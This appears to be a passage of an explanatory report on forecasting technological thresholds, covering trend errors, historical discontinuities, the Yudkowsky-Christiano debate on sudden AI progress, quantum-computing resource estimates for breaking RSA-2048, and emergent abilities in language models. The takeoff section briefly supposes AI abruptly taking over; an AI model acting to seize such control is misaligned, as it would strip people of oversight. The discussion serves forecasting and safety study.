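The most damaging error in Cotra's forecast was a growth rate that she set too low, and any forecast based on a trend can go wrong in the same way. Researchers can measure how large such errors usually are by hindcasting, which means picking a past date, fitting a trend to the data available then, and comparing the projection with what happened. Other researchers have looked for single advances that went far beyond the trend.

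### How far trend forecasts miss

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for forecasting cost, using cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's only slightly behind. Information technology improved faster than most of the others, but its curve had the same shape.

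The two laws forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as x^(−w), where x is total production, and x grows with time t as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Comparing the two forecasts therefore does little to reveal errors.

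Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so the cost does not tend to return to its earlier trend after a bad year.

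A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The future shocks contribute K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 20, so the error in the estimated growth rate contributes twice as much as the shocks. With twenty yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 5.

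Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts. Each forecast used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. A version of the model that allows for this fitted well.

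Even so, the test somewhat favored the method, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster with only the early years of data could not have known which to drop.

### From a trend to a range of dates

The same formula turns a trend into a probability for each possible crossing date. Over 20 years of data, hard disks had a drift of −0.58 and a K of 0.32, so their price halved about every 14 months. Suppose a function needs storage to become 32 times cheaper. Since ln 32 is 3.47, the trend gets there in about six years. The chance that the price is low enough after τ years is

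Φ((0.58τ − 3.47) / (0.32 × √(τ + τ²/19))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 19 is the number of yearly changes in the data. The last column below uses the version in which good and bad years cluster.

| Years from now | Chance, independent shocks | Chance, clustered shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 24% | 30% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 73% | 67% |
| 8 | 86% | 79% |
| 10 | 97% | 92% |

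With clustered shocks, an 80% range runs from about 4 to 9.6 years, extending further on the late side. This assumes the forecaster knows the requirement exactly. A tenfold error in the requirement would move the date by another four years.

A fast trend also doesn't, on average, make the range of dates much narrower. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K typically about three quarters of the drift. Dividing an error in price by the drift gives the error in date, so the extra noise roughly cancels the benefit of a faster trend. But individual technologies can be far from this average. K is about half the drift for disks and one and a half times the drift for solar panels, so for the same expected wait, the range of dates is more than twice as wide for solar panels.

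Solar panels are also the technology whose future prices they forecast. Modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and the central forecast had prices continuing to fall about 10% a year, to about $0.27 in 2024. By then Chinese factories were selling them for around $0.10, far below the central forecast but still inside the model's 95% range.

The model makes large jumps very unlikely, though. If disk prices followed it exactly, they would fall tenfold within one year less than once in ten million years. Farmer and Lafond found little sign in their data that extreme shocks were more common than the model assumes, but they looked only at costs, and most of their records covered less than 30 years.

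### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for jumps in many other measures. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until April 2020) gives the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 makes 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

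The researchers assembled 21 case studies and measured 38 trends in them. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. Many of the records were so sparse or erratic that nobody could say where the next point should have been, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the past. Ten events passed both tests, with a clear jump of more than a hundred years in at least one trend:

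| Event | Measure | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
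| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. Such jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend, although the chance of one in any given year was only about 0.1%. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought.

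None of the ten concerned computing. The closest trends were chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, errors in the ImageNet competition, and three measures of telecommunications capacity. None of these had a jump of even ten years. Grace found the chess ratings so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out.

The choice of unit explains part of this. On a trend that doubles every 18 months, ten years of progress is a factor of 100, and a hundred years is a factor of about 10^20, which no invention could deliver. On a trend that rises by half a percent a year, as the brightness of artificial light did before the 1940s, a hundred years of progress is a gain of only 65%. In an online discussion of these figures, one participant considered a secret government project that spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects were spending about $100 million. At the pace at which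 training compute was then growing, it would have put the field slightly less than four years ahead. (Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws.)

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper, hyperbolic curve that the Royal Navy's ships had followed. Similarly, Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth one year ahead of the trend in travel time and 27.5 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm.

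### How common jumps are in general

AI Impacts mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain a jump, so its 32% can't be the share for technology as a whole, and the group describes its figures as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each and decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which left four, or 8%.

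Sempere took the "third" from the 32% figure, and a researcher from AI Impacts questioned this. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on his list and found large, clear jumps in three of the seven he considered strong cases, which suggests that a third is too low. But some of his categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, at least one of which will probably jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to settle the question. If the true share were 32%, finding two jumps among eight would be about as likely as finding three.

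His quick judgments were also open to dispute. He counted the transistor as a big jump, partly because engineers could shrink the MOSFET, the type used in nearly all modern chips, much further than earlier kinds. Others pointed out that the first MOSFETs were slow and unreliable, and that when they appeared in 1959, calculations per dollar kept improving at about the same rate.

Together, the two counts suggest that roughly one technology in ten has at some point in its history made a jump that almost anyone would recognise, though neither count gives a precise rate.

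### Where the jumps came from

Many of the jumps were in features that few people were trying to maximise. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, compared with 0.7 in everything else. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, but with small payloads and poor accuracy, because the German army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. The pattern may arise because when many people compete to improve a measure, they have usually already taken the easy gains, but Grace lists this as a question still to be tested.

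Nuclear weapons depended on a new physical principle. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by weight, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

Transatlantic flight is the case most like a threshold in computing. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but they could not break the transatlantic speed record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, the record immediately rose about fourfold. Speed and range had both improved gradually, and the record jumped because the crossing required a minimum range.

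Grace argues that people could have predicted the intercontinental missile in the same way. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at about 7,000 knots or more. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have forecast a jump in the speed record when rockets reached that range. Forecasters can look for other technologies that are improving quickly but cannot yet compete because they fall short on some other measure.

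Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace had not measured this pattern carefully, but if it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect fast progress to continue rather than return to the old rate.

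### Smooth measures and new functions

A trend can also stay smooth while people gain entirely new functions. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump between 1840 and 2015 in the best combination of data rate and distance achieved by any communication system, although people got the telephone, television and online video in that time. Similarly, penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis. It was apparently not much more effective than the previous treatment, and its main advantage was that it was far less unpleasant, which the death rate does not measure.

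In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) adds that the first version of a technology is almost always nearly useless. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. It also failed within weeks. It would barely have changed a broad measure of communication, though it was the first device that could get even a short message across the ocean within a day.

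Korzekwa also found that progress usually speeds up after such an advance, though computer hardware is an obvious exception, because Moore's law stayed smooth through several changes of underlying technology. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

### Sudden or gradual AI

AI Impacts did this work to find out whether AI progress is likely to jump as it approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. If it does, one developer could gain a decisive lead before anyone else could react.

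AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for a jump. The group found none of them convincing but considered the question open. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, so its starting assumption that jumps are extremely rare is weaker now.

One argument for a sudden jump in AI is based on human evolution. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes, yet only humans build power stations, so a modest improvement in AI might have an equally dramatic effect. The review replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering, and an ability that nobody is optimising can change abruptly. AI developers, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more steadily. The review also suggests that humans may owe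 much of their success to language and shared knowledge, not to greater individual intelligence.

Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, and so on. In its review, the group replied that feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. It said it would take the argument more seriously if measurements of the actual loop pointed to very fast growth.

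Someone might also discover a simple method that is most of what intelligence requires. According to the review, though, people have discovered many simple things before, mostly without causing a jump.

The value of a system might leap when it passes some critical level, even if technical progress is smooth. The review includes an invented example in response to this objection, a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets reach 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed early, and the first such guns would cost nearly a hundred times as much, so speed would jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destruction. But the argument holds only if people can see the critical level in advance and know how to spend money on reaching it.

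The argument from uneven skills looks stronger after the 2020 study. To replace a person, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough to sell might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. The review dismissed this argument because machines often replace one another and large jumps are rare, but said that overlooked jumps of this kind would be a reason to reconsider. Transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile turned out to be such jumps. The review's other reply still holds. People can use a machine for the parts it does well long before it can do the whole job, as drivers do with satellite navigation, and this spreads the gain over time.

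Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had the best-known dispute on the subject in 2021. Christiano expects that before the first extremely powerful AI system exists, slightly worse AI will already have changed the world. He also thinks that small groups make large leaps mostly in fields where little money is at stake. The Wright brothers had few serious competitors, whereas AI has thousands of researchers and enormous budgets.

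Yudkowsky agrees that there will be earlier systems but doubts that they will matter much. He thinks a system with 95% of the necessary technology may not have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. Critics of Christiano's argument about crowded fields add that whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly one defines it. In 1903, few people were working on aeroplanes, but many were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships.

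Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted Sempere's 24% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some time. But he thought the chance of one at a particular point, such as when AI first matches people, was at most about 5%. He would raise that estimate if general intelligence differed in kind from what neural networks already do, as nuclear energy differs from chemical energy, but he saw no good reason to think so. Yudkowsky's side considers the record of ships and bridges nearly irrelevant, because humans already show what general intelligence can do.

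As an economic test, Christiano proposed whether the world's output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which he expects it to do. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its present rate until AI abruptly takes over. Growth of 3% is therefore consistent with both views for now, but several years at 10% or more would count against Yudkowsky's. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a sudden change about a one-third chance.

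Gradual progress could also be very quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves without a sudden leap. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

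## Quantum computers: a threshold calculated in advance, 1994 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not settle their dispute by measurement, because nobody knows what level of ability their arguments depend on or how near today's AI is to it. In quantum computing, engineers have for decades known the level they need. By 1996 theorists had proved that a quantum computer can be made reliable if its parts make errors less often than some threshold rate. Later work put that rate near 1% for the most common design, and in 2024 Google reported a processor that was clearly below it. Researchers have also calculated how large a machine must be to break widely used encryption, although their estimate has fallen a thousandfold since the early 2010s.

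### Reliable qubits from unreliable ones

A qubit is a physical object, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom, with two states, 0 and 1. It can also be in a combination of both, called a superposition. Describing a superposition of one qubit takes two numbers, called amplitudes, and describing n qubits together takes 2^n. Measuring the qubits yields only one string of 0s and 1s, so a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before measurement.

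In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. RSA, a common encryption system, is secure only while nobody can split a very large number in the public key into its two prime factors. In RSA-2048 that number has 2,048 binary digits. Shor's method looks for a repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 21, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the same six repeat. Half of six is three, and 2³ is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7, which shares the factor 7 with 21, and 9, which shares the factor 3. For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on all the powers in superposition and then use the cancelling of amplitudes to find the pattern's length.

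Qubits are fragile, though. In 2024 the best processors with many qubits made an error in about one operation in 1,000, while many applications need fewer than one in ten billion, according to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024). Engineers therefore spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits. Extra qubits repeatedly check whether groups of neighbours are consistent, without revealing the stored value, and a program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred. Engineers can't make copies and take a vote, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. The physical error rate is how often the physical components fail, and the logical error rate is how often the stored value goes wrong despite the correction.

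Extra qubits help correct errors, but they can also fail. The threshold theorem is the quantum counterpart of von Neumann's limit for majority gates. Under the theorem, if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th, a larger code has a lower logical error rate, and engineers can make that rate as low as they like by adding qubits. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes encoding above p_th as "self defeating".

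Most engineers plan around the surface code, which needs only a flat grid of qubits connected to their nearest neighbours. Its logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where the distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored value without triggering any check. A distance-7 code can correct any three errors, so at least four must happen together to defeat it. The chance of four independent errors is proportional to p⁴, which is where the exponent (7 + 1)/2 comes from. A code of distance d uses d² qubits for the data and d² − 1 for the checks. Raising d by two divides the logical error rate by p_th/p.

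Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) put the threshold at a physical error rate of 0.7% to 0.8%, at the lower end of the theoretical range of 0.7% to 1.1%. Adding qubits helps much less when the error rate is just below the threshold than when it is far below. At a physical error rate of 0.5%, increasing the code distance from 3 to 17, which takes 577 qubits instead of 17, reduced logical errors only about 15-fold. The formula gives a reduction of more than a millionfold for the same increase at 0.1%.

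### What Google's Willow chip showed

Willow has 105 superconducting qubits, enough for one distance-7 code. Google's team also ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on parts of the same chip. They stored a value, ran up to 250 cycles of checks at 1.1 microseconds per cycle, and measured how often the value was wrong. Each step up in distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, to 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

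These figures are enough to calculate the code size needed for an error rate of one in a million per cycle. The rate has to fall from 0.00143 to 0.000001, a factor of 1,430. Each increase of two in the code distance d divides the rate by 2.14, and log(1,430)/log(2.14) is 9.5, so it would take ten increases, giving d = 7 + 20 = 27. Each logical qubit would then need 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits, which agrees with Google's own projection.

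Breaking RSA-2048 requires a much lower logical error rate. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) planned for 12-hour runs with up to 1,600 logical qubits and a million cycles per second. That gives about 7 × 10^13 chances for a logical error, so he aimed for one error in 10^15 chances. At that rate, 93% of runs finish without a logical error. The table applies the surface-code formula to both targets, assuming that only the physical error rate changes.

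| Physical error rate | Reduction per step | Distance for 1 in 10^6 | Distance for 1 in 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow's | 2.14 | 27 (1,457 qubits) | 81 (13,121 qubits) |
| Half of Willow's | 4.28 | 15 (449 qubits) | 43 (3,697 qubits) |
| A quarter of Willow's | 8.56 | 9 (161 qubits) | 29 (1,681 qubits) |

Gidney assumes that distance 25 is enough for a logical error rate of one in 10^15. By the same formula, the logical error rate would have to fall by a factor of about 11 with each step up in distance, which requires a physical error rate about a fifth of Willow's. A million qubits of Willow's quality would therefore not be enough to break RSA-2048 with his method.

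Google's team also used Willow only to store a logical qubit, not to calculate with one, and any logical error rate given for a distance above 7 is an extrapolation. When the team deliberately added errors, the logical error rate rose somewhat less than the formula predicts. The error-suppression factor of 2.14 came from a decoder that took 24 microseconds per cycle, too slow to keep up with the chip. A faster decoder, tested up to distance 5 on a 72-qubit processor, kept up and achieved a factor of 2.0.

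The most worrying result came when the team tested a simpler code, which protects against only one kind of error at a time, at distances up to 29. The error rate stopped falling at about one in 10^10 because bursts of errors hit many qubits at once about every hour. The team did not know what caused the bursts. Gidney's target error rate is 100,000 times lower than this limit.

The threshold theorem describes a phase transition, since adding qubits makes errors rarer instead of more common once the error rate falls below a critical value. Willow crossed that threshold, but users could not do anything new with it. Breaking encryption separately requires a certain number of good enough qubits that can run for long enough.

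### The falling number of qubits

At the start of the 2010s, researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Gidney and Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), assuming a flat grid of qubits with an error rate of 0.1% and a million cycles per second. In 2025, Gidney lowered it to fewer than a million under the same assumptions.

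He lowered the requirement with better algorithms. An approximate form of arithmetic let him use far fewer logical qubits, and a denser code stored each idle one in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. He also found ways to reduce the resources needed to prepare the special states that some operations consume. The requirement fell from a billion qubits to a million in about 13 years, halving roughly every 16 months, about as fast as the compute needed to match AlexNet.

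Some of the later reduction in qubits came from accepting a longer running time. The earlier design needed 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 900,000 qubits for five days, or 107 million qubit-hours. That is over 95% fewer qubits but only a third fewer qubit-hours.

Gidney saw no way to reduce the count another tenfold without changing the physical assumptions, and within a year other groups had changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent et al., 2026) keeps his error rate and cycle time but uses codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, which requires connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu et al., 2026) proposes using atoms, which lasers can move next to each other, though each cycle then takes about a thousand times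 longer. Its smallest designs could factor RSA-2048 with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, but a run would take years. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a type of superconducting qubit that never flips between 0 and 1 by mistake and so needs protection from only one other kind of error. Its count is 23,000 qubits, or 45,000 in a less favourable case.

Others kept improving the original design. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) uses Gidney's hardware model and offers a choice between a smaller machine and a faster one.

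| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same error rate, longer connections |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 0.1% errors, slow cycles |
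| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 23,000 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits with no bit-flips |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.7 days | Same as Gidney |
| The same, larger machine | 3.18 million | 16 hours | Same as Gidney |

The design in the table with the fewest qubits is not necessarily the easiest to build. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) object that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others and lacks an efficient decoder. They consider a larger flat grid better understood and probably more feasible. Most of them work at Google, which builds flat grids, but the objection is reasonable. A forecaster who follows only the lowest published qubit count will overestimate how much easier the task has become, because part of the difficulty has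 moved from the number of qubits to their quality and connections.

Their own estimate concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and most cryptocurrencies with shorter keys than RSA's. They calculate that fewer than 500,000 qubits on a flat grid could break a 256-bit key in roughly 20 minutes, so quantum computers may be able to break these keys before they can break RSA-2048. They withheld the circuits but published a cryptographic proof that lets others check the circuits' size without seeing them.

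AI has also begun to lower the requirement. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using language models to design the factoring circuit. The circuit needs fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's 2025 design.

### Expert forecasts and official deadlines

Multiplying Willow's 105 qubits to a million takes about 13 doublings. If the number of good qubits doubled every year from 2024, a machine would reach a million in late 2037. If the requirement also kept halving every 16 months, the two would meet in about 2032. But the yearly doubling is invented. Processors below the threshold are too new for anyone to have a long record to project, and in March 2026, Cain and colleagues put the most advanced at a few hundred qubits at most. (Experimenters had trapped 6,100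 atoms in one array, but without computing with them.)

Forecasters therefore mostly ask experts. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that a quantum computer able to factor an RSA-2048 number within 24 hours would be built. On average, the experts put the chance at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. Each average is a range because the experts chose from ranges of probability, which can be read pessimistically or optimistically. A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported 19% to 34% within ten years.

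The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In a 2026 review, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the security consultant Marin Ivezic points out that one of the ranges runs from 30% to 70%, so the average can move noticeably if two or three people change their answers. The number of respondents had fallen from 37 in 2023, and none was based in China. The survey also closed before the new estimates of early 2026.

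Those estimates are less relevant to the survey's question because of its 24-hour limit. Gidney's million-qubit machine would take longer than that. The 3.18-million-qubit design would pass on his hardware assumptions, so the number of qubits needed for this test has fallen about sixfold since 2019, not twentyfold. The cat-qubit design could pass with 611,000 qubits, if cat qubits work as assumed.

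Some people expect the machine much sooner. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned in April 2026 that hardware experts now expect one by around 2029 (Ivezic, 2026, *Aaronson Warns*).

Most official deadlines fall between that date and the survey's even-odds date, which is between about 2035 and 2040. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to switch by the end of 2030 to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Canada has given its federal departments until the end of 2031 for high-priority systems. A draft from NIST, the American standards agency, would discourage the vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports those dates because he would rather security did not depend on progress being slow.

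A deadline has to come well before the expected date because people can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Mosca's rule is to add the years that data must stay secret to the years that switching will take. If the total is longer than the wait for the machine, some of the data will be exposed. For an organisation that must keep data secret for ten years and needs five years to switch, the relevant figure is the chance of a machine within fifteen years, which is 51% to 70% in the survey.

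### A route without a quantum computer

The survey and the qubit estimates cover only one way of breaking encryption, which is with a quantum computer. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing AI models it had not released, had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how close the findings come to breaking encryption in practice.

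Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their migration, citing these discoveries as well as quantum computers. Anthropic and seven other technology companies supported the call in their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027.

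Mosca and Piani's survey asked only about quantum computers, so someone could have given perfectly accurate probabilities in it and still have been surprised by this. A forecast covering any means of breaking widely used encryption would have needed a separate probability for new mathematics, which has no measure like the qubit count to project.

Organisations that had already switched because of quantum computers were also protected against these weaknesses. But post-quantum methods can have flaws too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's December advice was also to build systems that can change algorithms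 easily.

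## Abilities that appear suddenly in language models, 2020 to 2025

Pretraining loss falls predictably as language models grow, but some abilities stay absent for a long time and then appear. Theorists calculated the error rate that a quantum computer needs, but no comparable theory exists for the pretraining loss at which a language model gains a particular ability.

### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

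Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and looked for formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute. Researchers call these formulas scaling laws. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training text, the loss was about

(8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. With compute C, the loss falls as C^(−0.050) if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. These trends are dependable, and some held while the inputs grew more than ten-million-fold. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is still unclear why loss falls as a power law.

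OpenAI tested the curve on much larger models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Training the largest, GPT-3, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per token. Loss stayed close to the curve as compute increased another hundredfold. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant in a workshop on GPT-3 said that the growth in abilities "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

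Arithmetic scores improved much less regularly. OpenAI's researchers used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved problems before a new one, and marked an answer right only if every digit was correct. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlights the results for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and GPT-3 got 80%. GPT-3 used about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, which by the scaling law should lower the loss by only about 12%.

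A search of GPT-3's training text found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems used to test it. Its mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it had not simply memorised the answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, scores rose steadily with model size rather than jumping.

Ganguli and colleagues explain how a model can gain an ability suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it, so performance on a task can change quickly with little effect on the average. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives the correct digit rises from 10% to 90%, the loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2, but the overall loss falls by only about 0.00002. A smooth loss curve could even be the sum of many small jumps at different times.

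A developer can therefore justify the cost of a large model from the loss curve without knowing which abilities the model will have, and may not know them all even after training. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. People did not discover that GPT-3 could do this until several months after its public release.

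### The definition of an emergent ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these surprising abilities and called them emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them. On a chart of score against compute, the score stays near chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. They compare this to a phase transition and cite Huberman and Hogg's 1987 prediction that large AI systems would undergo such transitions.

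"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes three-digit addition and subtraction among its examples. GPT-3 models began to score above chance at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, with 13 billion parameters. On a similar set of arithmetic problems, Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters, so the scale at which an ability appears depends on the model family as well as the task.

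Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when the prompt contained one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. But Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. Nothing in the earlier flat scores suggested that a larger model of the same kind would succeed.

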